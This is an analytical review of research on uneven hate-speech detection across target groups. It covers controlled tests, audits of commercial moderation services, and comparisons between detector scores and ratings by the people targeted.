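In *Disentangling Biases in LLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, a set of talk slides about this work, Jin attributes uneven performance across groups to "training data availability and (implicit) intended use", without the hedge "hypothesize". Intended use is a different explanation from a shortage of examples. Zhou and colleagues trained ToxDect-RoBERTa to detect toxic tweets, and a calm statement that women should stay at home may fall outside what they wanted it to catch. Jin ends the slides by warning that confounding factors remain "even in our very controlled experiments".

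A comparison with HateCheck gives the hypothesis mixed support. The BERT detector that Röttger and colleagues trained on the Founta tweets also did worse on women, disabled people and immigrants, so two detectors with different architectures share three weak groups and a source of training data. But the BERT detector caught at least 60% of the template hate against trans people, while ToxDect-RoBERTa caught 35% of the hate against them in GPT-HateCheck. Even if the Founta tweets contain too little about trans people, the BERT detector still caught simple attacks on them. To catch the hate in the varied sentences, a detector may need knowledge that the templates do not require, such as the stereotype that trans people are "just confused". The two detectors also learned from different labels, since only ToxDect-RoBERTa's positive class included abuse without hate.

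### Mild and intense stereotypes

Jin and colleagues also found in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* that detectors are more accurate on sentences that express intense stereotypes than on sentences that express mild ones, which suggests a different cause.

They measured intensity with the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that describes how people see a group on two scales, warmth and competence. An entailment model judged whether each sentence expressed warmth or coldness towards the group, and whether it called the group competent or incompetent. The warmth score combines four probabilities:

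warmth = P(implies warmth) + P(contradicts coldness) − P(contradicts warmth) − P(implies coldness)

The warmth score ranges from −2 to 2, and the competence score works the same way. An obscene sentence about immigrants and their "stupid cultures" scored about −2 on both scales. A sentence that called women too emotional to make good decisions scored 0 for warmth and −1 for competence.

Jin and colleagues then grouped sentences with similar scores into ten clusters. Perspective was more accurate on clusters farther from zero on the two scales, and the other four detectors showed a similar trend.

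This is an alternative to the representation explanation because it does not depend on how many training examples a group has. If detectors miss mild hate against anyone, they will have low recall for any group that mostly receives mild hate. Adding more violent threats against that group to the training data would not help much. The two explanations can also overlap. Jin and colleagues note that researchers usually collect hate-speech datasets by searching for keywords, which favours explicit hate. The training data may therefore lack mild sentences about every group, rather than sentences of all kinds about a few groups.

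The group averages allow a rough check. For each group, the table gives the mean score of the hateful sentences in GPT-HateCheck, the distance of that mean from zero, and Perspective's original recall.

| Target group | Mean warmth | Mean competence | Distance from zero | Perspective's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | −1.12 | −1.32 | 1.73 | 0.55 |
| Women | −1.06 | −1.32 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
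| Gay people | −1.28 | −1.06 | 1.66 | 0.95 |
| Black people | −1.11 | −1.19 | 1.63 | 0.97 |
| Muslims | −1.18 | −1.11 | 1.62 | 0.95 |
| Immigrants | −1.12 | −1.14 | 1.60 | 0.58 |
| Trans people | −1.15 | −1.07 | 1.57 | 0.85 |

Hate against disabled people and women is the most intense on average, so it should be the easiest to catch if intensity explained the gaps, but Perspective caught little more than half of it. Intensity could help explain the low recall for hate against immigrants, which has the second-lowest average intensity, but the averages differ little between groups. Even a group with a high average could have many mild sentences.

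The kind of stereotype may matter more than its overall strength. The sentences about women and disabled people have the lowest competence scores but are relatively mild in coldness. Jin and colleagues point out a set of hateful sentences about these two groups that combine very low competence scores with higher warmth scores than usual. Such sentences are condescending rather than hostile, and a detector trained to detect hostility could easily miss them. Perspective's recall is high for the three groups with the coldest sentences (gay people, Muslims and trans people). The sentences about Black people don't fit this pattern, though, because they are about as cold as those about disabled people, and Perspective caught 97% of the sentences about Black people.

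Emotion does not distinguish the hate against these two groups either. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o label the main emotion in each sentence, and disgust was the most prominent in hate against both Black people and disabled people. Overall accuracy did vary with emotion. ToxDect-RoBERTa correctly classified 66% of the sentences expressing disgust, but only 35% of those expressing disapproval. HateBERT correctly classified only 32% of the harmless sentences with negative emotions, a category that includes replies condemning hate.

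The evidence for the effect of intensity also has weaknesses. It is a trend across ten clusters. These contain harmless sentences as well as hateful ones, so the trend concerns accuracy rather than recall. The intensity scores come from a model and may partly measure how explicit a sentence is. And intensity cannot explain the score shifts on HateCheck, where the wording is the same for every group.

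### Labels, repetition and difficulty

The labels in GPT-HateCheck depend on what GPT-3.5 and the entailment model treat as hate. Raters disagreed with about 7% of the labels they checked. This many errors could not produce a 74-point gap, but they matter more for the 16-point gap between women and gay people in Llama Guard 3 8B. Common phrases in the hateful sentences include "terrible drivers" and "needy and clingy" for women, and "a drain on our economy" for immigrants. Some readers would call these sexist or xenophobic but not hate speech. A detector that does not flag them may have learned a narrower definition of hate.

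GPT-3.5 also repeated itself in the hateful sentences about disabled people. Five of the most frequent phrases are versions of "a burden", and together they occur 61 times in roughly 400 sentences. A detector that does not treat "burden" as a sign of hate could lose up to 15 points of recall on these sentences. Real abuse of disabled people may be more varied or rely on other ideas. Jin and colleagues also examined 1,200 real posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites, but they analysed the posts' emotions and stereotypes and did not measure recall for each group.

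No one has shown that the sentences about different groups are equally hard to classify. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that classifiers trained on hate against particular groups struggle with hate against others, and that the words typical of hate against each group often refer to that group's history and stereotypes. This makes the representation explanation more plausible, since a detector would learn little about attacks on disabled people from attacks on Muslims. It also makes it unlikely that the sentences are equally hard. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the AUC of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, two families of general language models, varies between target groups in a similar way across models. This shared pattern could come from the test posts, their labels, or similar training data.

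Results can also change with the model that writes the sentences. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 groups from six language models and labelled them all by hand. Perspective's F1 was 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.62 on text from GPT-4. False alarms account for much of the drop. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 82% for GPT-3.5 to 46% for GPT-4, which used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, against 17% for GPT-3.5. A rerun, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), again found that detectors do worse on text from GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on text from GPT-3.5. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones.

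The ranking of groups also varies. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on the HateBench texts and found recall of 85% for religion, 83% for national origin, 81% for disability, 80% for race, 77% for gender and 73% for sexuality. On GPT-HateCheck, the 8B model had caught 99% of the hate against gay people and done worst on immigrants.

These categories are broader than HateCheck's groups, which explains some of the difference. Sexuality includes straight people, the subgroup with the lowest F1 (64%), and gender includes men (74%). Zhang and colleagues attribute uneven performance partly to the limited coverage of groups in existing training data, and hate against straight people may well be rare in that data. The two tests also differ in what they count as hate. HateBench includes straight people as possible targets of hate speech, while GPT-HateCheck labels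 "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society" as non-hateful.

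## Audits of commercial services and current moderation models

Controlled tests use sentences that researchers or language models wrote for testing. An audit runs existing datasets, including posts by real users, through commercial services. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit by David Hartmann and five co-authors, covers Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. The auditors sent these services about five million queries between March and August 2024.

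Some of the audit's results seem to contradict the controlled tests. Perspective caught only 55% of the hateful sentences about disabled people in GPT-HateCheck, but in the audit it separated hateful from harmless comments about disabled people almost perfectly on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.95.

### Misses by dataset

The auditors used four collections of English texts, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. The comments in Civil Comments are long, averaging 48 words, while HateXplain's posts are short. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate. SBIC consists of real posts, many of which rely on stereotypes. ToxiGen's machine-written statements often contain no word that signals hate, such as one that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin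 in their skin.

Each service returns scores for several categories. For each dataset, the auditors picked the categories closest to that dataset's label and used the highest score among them. The table gives the percentage of hateful texts each service missed and, in brackets, the percentage of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
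| Amazon | 51.9 (7.2) | 25.1 (12.9) | 20.0 (44.2) | 8.1 (7.5) |
| Google | 35.5 (39.1) | 22.4 (50.3) | 4.0 (76.8) | 1.8 (58.4) |
| Microsoft | 63.9 (16.4) | 42.0 (32.0) | 10.3 (61.2) | 28.1 (20.4) |
| OpenAI | 56.0 (3.3) | 53.4 (9.0) | 8.9 (41.1) | 25.6 (17.1) |
| Perspective | 75.4 (1.2) | 55.0 (21.8) | 20.6 (42.3) | 20.9 (3.3) |

All five services missed a larger share of the hate in ToxiGen and SBIC than in the two collections of explicit hate. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hate in Civil Comments and 75.4% in ToxiGen. Google's low miss rates are weak evidence of accurate detection, because it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four collections.

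The ToxiGen figures given here for OpenAI, 56.0% missed and 3.3% wrongly flagged, are corrected from the audit. The audit prints 33.2% missed and 5.6% wrongly flagged, which would give an accuracy of 80.6% on a balanced set, but the same row of its table lists 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a shorter audit of four of the services, reports 56.0% missed and 33.2% wrongly flagged, which does not match that accuracy either. The corrected figures reproduce both the accuracy and the F1 in the table, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point and later swapped two columns. The figures describe OpenAI's older text-only model, since the auditors finished their queries just before the company introduced the current one.

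### AUC by group

For each target group, the auditors published AUC but not miss rates. The table shows three of the five services.

| Target group | Perspective, Civil Comments | Perspective, ToxiGen | OpenAI, Civil Comments | OpenAI, ToxiGen | Google, Civil Comments | Google, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
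| Black people | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disabled people | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Jewish people | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Asian people | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Latino people | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The auditors conclude that the services were most accurate on posts about women and much less accurate on posts about LGBTQIA+, disabled and Jewish people. For disabled people, this conclusion depends on Google, whose AUC for them is worse than chance. Across the other four services, the average AUC for disabled people is the second highest of the eight groups on ToxiGen and tied for second with women on Civil Comments.

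Google's problem was also false alarms rather than missed hate. Its false alarm rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for the worst-affected group. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 hateful and 200 harmless, it flagged 385. It must therefore have caught at least 185 of the hateful ones, a recall of over 92%, but it was almost useless for telling hateful statements from harmless ones.

Perspective's ranking of groups by AUC is close to the reverse of its ranking by recall in the controlled tests. On Civil Comments, its AUC was higher for disabled people and women than for Black and LGBTQIA+ people. On GPT-HateCheck, its recall was much lower for disabled people and women than for Black people and gay people. Both rankings could have the same cause. If the word "gay" raises a text's score, the detector catches more of the hate that contains it, but harmless texts with the word also score high,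 which lowers the AUC. If "disabled" raises the score less, hateful and harmless texts stay well separated, but the detector misses many hateful texts because they score below the threshold.

The auditors' swap test supports this only in part. They replaced a minority term with the matching majority term, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24. Terms for Latino people scored lower than the matching terms for white people in most tests. But terms for Black people and for women raised scores only a little. The test gave no usable result for disability, because the templates had no disability terms and HateXplain supplied only 31 suitable sentences.

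The auditors' version of AUC also hides differences in recall. They calculated what they call pinned AUC by mixing the texts about a group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. In about a quarter of the pairs of a hateful and a harmless text, both texts then come from the random half, which dilutes any difference between groups. A downward shift in a group's scores also has opposite effects on AUC, because it makes hateful texts about the group harder to tell from harmless texts about others but harmless texts about the group easier to tell from hateful texts about others.

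The invented detector described earlier scored every post about disabled people 0.25 lower than the matching post about Muslims. If the posts about Muslims make up the rest of the data, its pinned AUC for disabled people is 0.91, although it catches only half of the hate against them at a threshold of 0.5. The good AUC for women likewise does not rule out low recall. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues wrote that biases concerning women seemed to have been "mostly rectified", but they based this on pinned AUC and swap tests.

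The auditors describe missed hate by group but don't give the rates, so there is no way to tell how large the gaps are. Most services frequently missed hate against disabled people in ToxiGen and SBIC. They also tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people, especially Microsoft's service. Elsewhere in the paper, the auditors single out LGBTQIA+ people as the targets of implicit hate that the services missed. Perspective missed three quarters of all the hate in ToxiGen, so frequent misses for one group don't by themselves show a gap.

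The samples are also small for some groups. ToxiGen supplied 202 statements about women, and Civil Comments supplied 130 comments about Latino people, only half of which are hateful.

### Threshold, wording and labels

Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, so the threshold was far too high for this dataset. Its overall AUC there was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate. If the scores of hateful and harmless statements followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would have cut the misses from 75% to about 25%, with false alarms on about 25% of the harmless statements. On Civil Comments, where the overall AUC was 0.97, the same calculation gives about 9% for both misses and false alarms. The threshold can therefore explain most of Perspective's misses on ToxiGen, but not why ToxiGen is harder than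 Civil Comments.

The choice of threshold can also change which group has the worst results. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the 2026 rerun of the HateBench study, set each detector's threshold to maximise its F1 on the whole dataset. Nearly all the detectors then did badly on texts about gay people because they flagged so many harmless ones. This problem disappeared with the original study's thresholds. The exact numbers are doubtful, though, because the rerun reports that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, while the dataset has only about 230 texts per group.

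To find out why implicit hate is harder to detect, the auditors used SHAP, which masks words to estimate how much each one raises or lowers the score. In the hateful ToxiGen statements that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health", "brave" and "respect" lowered the scores. Two of the auditors also classified 1,086 missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain by hand. Depending on the service, 19–28% of the misses were implicit hate, 15–22% were hateful claims that read like neutral description, and 8–15% referred to the group by an unfamiliar name. Friendly words may be especially likely to make the services miss hate against disabled people, since contempt for them can take the form of pity, but the auditors did not break down these results by group.

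Civil Comments is easier than ToxiGen partly because its comments are longer. A 50-word comment is more likely to contain an insult that marks it as toxic than an 18-word ToxiGen statement. The auditors also made their overall test on both datasets easier by keeping only texts on which all annotators agreed.

Perspective has an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw made both Perspective and the dataset's labels. In their paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels in toxicity test sets usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good agreement with those labels then shows that Perspective has learned Jigsaw's scheme, but not that it recognises hate. Amazon's service may have had an advantage too, since it did so well on Jigsaw's data that Hartmann and colleagues suspected Amazon of having trained on it. The AUC of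 0.95 for disabled people is therefore weak evidence about the detection of hate that Jigsaw's annotators would not have called toxic.

Wrong labels explain a much smaller share of the misses on ToxiGen. The auditors judged 11% of the Perspective misses they read to be not hateful and were unsure about another 12%. If the same shares applied to ToxiGen and all of these texts were harmless, Perspective's miss rate there would fall only from 75% to about 70%.

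### A random day on Twitter

All four datasets reflect their makers' choices about where to look for hate or how to generate it. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HateDay* by sampling at random from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

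The detectors did far worse on these tweets than on the usual tests. Their average precision (another name for AUPRC) was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck and its versions in other languages. Some of this drop occurs because hate is rarer in the tweets. A detector that gave random scores would reach about 69% on the English HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, and 0.4% on the English tweets. Perspective's identity-attack score had the highest average precision of the detectors on those English tweets, at 10.1%.

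Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how much hate human moderators would find if they read only the tweets with the highest scores. Reading the top 1% would uncover 20–40% of the hate in most of the samples. Moderators would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets to find more than 80% of it.

The results by group agree only loosely with the controlled tests. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best detector for its sample did not rank it in the top 1%. Hate about gender made up a larger share of the misses than of all hate in seven of the 12 samples. Hate about race made up a smaller share of the misses in eight samples, and hate about religion did so in ten. Of these three results, only the one for religion is unlikely to be chance, since seven or eight out of 12 is close to an even split. Hate about politics made up a larger share of the misses in ten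 samples, but many definitions of hate speech do not protect political groups.

HateDay is too small to estimate recall by group reliably. Its samples contain between 31 hateful tweets (Kenya) and 430 (India). If 16 of the hateful tweets in one sample attacked women and a detector caught five, its recall would be 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 56%. Disability was targeted so rarely that the researchers counted it under "Other", together with caste, age, occupation and social class.

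The study includes a rough test of the representation explanation. For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked in the random tweets. The best detector performed better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). Its performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. Detectors were least likely to miss religious hate, which the datasets over-represent compared with the tweets, and often missed political hate, which few datasets cover.

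This fits the idea that the kind of training examples matters more than their number. But the correlation is based on 12 samples, some of which overlap in language. It also uses the focus of published datasets, not each detector's training data. Average precision also tends to rise with the share of hateful posts. India has the highest share of hateful posts and the highest score, so part of the correlation could come from differences in how common hate is.

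### The models replacing Perspective

Perspective's users need another tool by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is an obvious candidate because it is also free. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, OpenAI's current model, omni-moderation, caught 85.4% of the machine-written hate in the original HateBench texts, compared with 84.8% for the older text-only model and 87.3% for Perspective. Omni-moderation raised fewer false alarms than Perspective, with a precision of 0.82 against 0.77. Results would probably be somewhat worse in real use, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold on the same texts they tested it on.

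On a new set of machine-written texts, omni-moderation had a larger lead, with an F1 of 0.89 against Perspective's 0.83. But GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, had labelled those texts, and the researchers suspect that this favoured OpenAI's detector. Both detectors did much worse on a collection of human-written posts, where F1 was 0.52 for omni-moderation and 0.48 for Perspective.

GPT-5-mini's labels also show how a general language model performs as a moderator. The researchers gave it the United Nations' definition of hate speech and compared its labels for the original texts with human labels. It caught 91.8% of the hateful texts. Its F1 was lowest for Asian people (0.75), Black people (0.76) and non-binary people (0.77), and highest for Christians (0.96), Mormons (0.96) and men (0.92). Scores for women and disabled people fell in between. Most of its errors were false alarms (748, compared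 with 270 missed hateful texts), so the low F1 scores for Asian and Black people do not necessarily mean low recall.

The low average scores that Fasching and Lelkes found for template sentences about disabled people and immigrants do not always mean low recall, because the seven systems they tested start calling sentences hateful at different scores. They inferred from the verdicts a threshold of about 0.40 for omni-moderation and 0.629 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. The four general language models had no fixed threshold. Mistral Large, for example, began calling sentences hateful at a score of about 0.4 if they were about Christians and about 0.5 if they were about Asian people. With such a model, two groups can have the same average score but different recall.

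OpenAI's endpoint caught every hateful sentence in HateCheck when Willats and colleagues tested it, but it missed some here. The middle half of its scores spanned 0.747, and no score can exceed 1, so at least a quarter were 0.253 or lower, well below the threshold. These misses may involve groups that hate-speech policies don't usually cover, since about two fifths of the 125 groups are defined by traits like ideology, class, education or interests, such as "animal rights activists".

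Mistral's endpoint gave almost every hateful sentence a high score. The average was 0.943, and the middle half of the scores fell within a range of 0.014, so large recall gaps between groups are unlikely. The scores were high partly because the group names themselves raised them. The endpoint also scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them at 0.03 or below.

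These results and the controlled tests of Llama Guard 3 and the four Chinese models suggest that the gaps have narrowed most for disabled people and trans people, while some models still miss more hate against women and immigrants. The evidence comes from sentences written for tests, so it does not show that any gap has closed for real posts.

### Closed training data

An audit can show how a deployed service treats posts about each group on a given date, and anyone with access can repeat it. The results don't explain why any differences between groups occur. Of the five providers in *Lost in Moderation*, only Jigsaw discussed where its training data came from, and none of the services let outsiders inspect the data or the model.

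The auditors nonetheless suggest that the services miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people because training datasets contain too few examples of it. They cite earlier research on openly available models and their own finding that terms for Latino and Asian people got relatively low scores. A shortage of hateful examples could explain those scores, but so could a deliberate correction. For example, Jigsaw added training data to reduce false alarms on identity terms, which could also have lowered Perspective's scores for hateful posts containing those terms.

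Among the sentences that the auditors took from HateXplain for their swap test, 97% of those with a Muslim term were labeled hateful, compared with 45% of the 31 with a disability term. A detector trained on these sentences could learn to treat the word "Muslim" itself as a sign of hate. But outsiders do not know whether any of the five providers trained on HateXplain or similar data.

Providers can also change a service without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A publisher using the same threshold throughout would have seen Perspective flag far fewer such texts, and could not have found out whether Jigsaw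 had changed the training examples, the labels or the scaling of the scores.

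## Detector scores compared with ratings by the people targeted

Every recall figure depends on someone's judgement of which posts are hateful. If annotators don't recognise a kind of hate, they label it harmless, and a detector that misses it counts as correct. The invented counts below show how this can hide a recall gap.

| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful according to the people targeted | 100 | 100 |
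| Of these, labelled hateful by annotators | 95 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged by the detector | 82 | 60 |
| Measured recall | 82/95 = 86% | 60/70 = 86% |
| Recall according to the people targeted | 82% | 60% |

The measured gap is zero, but the gap according to the people targeted is 22 percentage points. If annotators recognise a share s of the hate against a group, then

recall = s × (recall on recognised hate) + (1 − s) × (recall on overlooked hate).

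A test that uses annotators' labels measures a detector's recall only on the hate those annotators recognised. A detector trained on similar labels has probably learned not to flag the hate they overlooked, so its true recall is lower for groups where annotators recognise a smaller share of the hate. Annotators can also label posts hateful that the people targeted find harmless, and a detector that doesn't flag those posts will then seem to miss hate.

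### Ableist comments

Disabled people rate ableist comments, those prejudiced against disabled people, as far more toxic than commercial classifiers' scores indicate. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate the toxicity of 200 comments, 175 of them ableist, from 1 to 10. They compared these ratings with scores from three toxicity classifiers (Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft's Azure service) and four language models (GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama). The ableist comments had a mean rating of 7.07 from disabled people and a mean score of 2.46 from the classifiers. The paper also lists individual means of 3.34, 3.39 and 4.03 for the three classifiers. These cannot average 2.46, but even the highest is about three points below the disabled raters' mean.

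An earlier version, posted in 2024 as *How Toxicity Classifiers and Large Language Models Respond to Ableism*, used 100 comments and only two language models. The researchers searched Reddit and Twitter for words such as "ableist" and "harassment", and added comments that disabled people had reported in earlier studies. They classed 58 comments as implicitly ableist, such as patronising remarks and invasive questions, and 27 as explicitly ableist, such as slurs and threats. The other 15 were respectful or unrelated to disability. Five disabled and three non-disabled people rated each comment.

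The table gives the mean toxicity ratings from this version, with the ratings by people and language models divided by ten. The last two columns are calculated from the published means.

| Rater | Implicit | Explicit | All ableist | Non-ableist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Non-disabled people | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
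| Gemini | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Azure | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Perspective | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The classifiers scored both ableist and non-ableist comments lower than people did, but the difference was much smaller for non-ableist comments. Part of the difference for non-ableist comments comes from the scale, since people could not rate a comment below 1 out of 10. In the larger study, only Azure's scores for non-ableist comments differed significantly from disabled people's ratings.

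Mean score and recall measure different things. As Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Perspective's scores are comparable to the fraction of raters who call a comment toxic. A score of 0.2 means that about one rater in five would call the comment toxic, not that it is mildly toxic. The classifiers were also better at ranking the comments than at matching the level of disabled people's ratings. The rank correlation between those ratings and the classifiers' average scores was 0.66, so a lower threshold would catch more of the ableist comments.

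A lower threshold would not catch all of the ableist comments, however. Half of the 100 comments got OpenAI scores of about 0.01 or lower. Only 15 of the 100 were non-ableist, so at least 35 of the 85 ableist comments scored that low. Perspective's identity-attack score averaged 0.07, so at most 15 comments can have reached 0.5. At that threshold, it caught no more than 18% of the ableist comments.

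Some of these misses reflect missing context. The researchers told the human raters that a disabled person was reading each comment, and they told the language models to identify harmful speech for disabled users. The classifiers received only the comment. Disabled people rated "I'm shocked you can't solve something so simple" 0.98 and the classifiers scored it 0.30, but nothing in the sentence refers to disability. Missing context does not explain the classifiers' score of 0.12 for "It's great that you have a partner, even though you're disabled", which mentions disability and which disabled people also rated 0.98. But many definitions of hate speech would not cover that remark, even though it is insulting.

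Scores also depend on what a system is asked to rate. Across all 100 comments, Gemini's mean was 3.7 out of 10 for toxicity but 6.1 for ableism, the same as disabled people's mean for ableism. Gemini could evidently detect much of the prejudice without rating it as toxic, so its low toxicity ratings don't necessarily mean that its training data lacked examples. In the larger study, however, Gemini's ableism ratings of the ableist comments were significantly lower than disabled people's, while those of GPT-4 and Claude were higher.

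Non-disabled people's ratings were much closer to disabled people's ratings than to the classifiers' scores. On the ableist comments, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.09, about a fifth of the gap between disabled people and the average classifier. The use of non-disabled annotators would explain only a small part of that gap if they work as carefully as these raters did. Ordinary annotators, who see a comment without being told about a disabled reader, may overlook more.

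The study covers only disability, so it cannot show that the classifiers underrate ableist comments more than racist or sexist ones. The researchers also included some comments that disabled people had already reported as ableist, which favours high ratings from disabled people. Still, the study suggests that the commercial services' frequent misses on ToxiGen and SBIC statements about disabled people could understate the problem, since neither collection relied on disabled people's judgement.

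### Ratings by immigrants, women and other groups

A small amount of evidence suggests that outsiders overlook hate against immigrants. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit that three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled for hate speech. Whenever each group was unanimous but the two groups disagreed, the immigrants had called the tweet hateful and the others had not. Many of these tweets contained hashtags such as "#illegals" and "#rapists". If only the second group's labels had been used, a detector that marked all of these tweets as not hateful would have been scored as correct every time. Combining all six annotators' labels produced a tie on each of these tweets, and the organisers chose the label for ties at random.

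Six people are too few to represent their groups. The control group consisted of researchers with a Western background, according to *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), so its members may have differed from the immigrants in more than migration history. The immigrants were also Muslim, so the result cannot explain why detectors catch a larger share of the hate against Muslims than of the hate against immigrants.

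Larger studies have found different results for women. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the target group and three outsiders rated each post. The posts came from ToxiGen, and GPT-4o had added an invented conversation to many of them. The two sets of raters disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders more often overlooked harm in posts about Asian people, but in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Black people and Jewish people, they more often saw harm where members of the group did not.

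These results suggest that outsiders' labels could exaggerate the recall gap for women. If annotators call a post toxic but women find it harmless, a detector loses recall by not flagging it. However, *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that female raters found a comment about women comedians significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than male raters did. Both groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech, so a yes-or-no hate speech label would have hidden the difference. This was only one comment, chosen as an illustration.

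Sachdeva and colleagues' main analysis concerned race. They used about 50,000 comments and 10,000 annotators, and separated how hateful a comment is from how strict its raters are. Their model is

log[P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question (a comment must be more hateful to score highly on "genocide" than on "insult"), α the rater's reluctance to give high ratings, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching rating k. They estimated α separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. For a typical Black rater, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were 1.42 times as high if a comment targeted Black people as if an equally hateful one targeted white people. For a typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97.

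Most of the detectors in the controlled tests caught nearly all hate against Black people, which suggests that outsiders' lower sensitivity to such hate is not enough to cause low recall. Whether annotators recognise the usual attacks on a group may matter more than the group's own sensitivity, and attacks on Black people often include well-known slurs. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) studied another possible influence, the stereotypes that annotators hold. An annotator who assumes that disabled people are helpless could easily read condescension as kindness.

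Goyal and colleagues found only small differences between groups of raters. They took 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments, a third mentioning LGBTQ people, a third mentioning African Americans and a third mentioning neither. Each comment received scores from five LGBTQ raters, five African American raters and a control group of five raters who were neither. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were about 4% higher for LGBTQ raters than for the control group, while African American raters did not differ significantly from the control group. For identity attacks, the odds of a higher rating were about 10% higher for LGBTQ raters and 6% higher for African American raters than for the control group.

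These averages hide large disagreements in both directions. All five LGBTQ raters and none of the control group called toxic a comment that described homosexuality and "transgender sex" as deviations from normal behaviour. But four of the five control raters and no LGBTQ rater objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." The screening test for raters may also have reduced the differences. Candidates had to match at least 75% of the answers the researchers had set, so people with a very different idea of toxicity probably failed.

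Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Suvarna and colleagues report trans people's ratings separately, so we can't tell from their results for LGBTQ raters whether outsiders overlook hate against trans people in particular.

### Training on different raters' labels

Goyal and colleagues trained three BERT models on the same comments, each with labels from a different group of raters, to test whether the raters' identity affects a detector. The table gives the AUC of each model and of Perspective.

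| Model | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, control group's labels | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| BERT, LGBTQ raters' labels | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| BERT, African American raters' labels | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was the best of the three on HateCheck and the worst on Civil Comments. Its lower score on Civil Comments may only mean that LGBTQ raters disagree with the people who labeled that dataset. The model trained on African American raters' labels did worst of the three on HateCheck, so labels from a targeted group do not always help. The AUC scores also don't show recall for each group.

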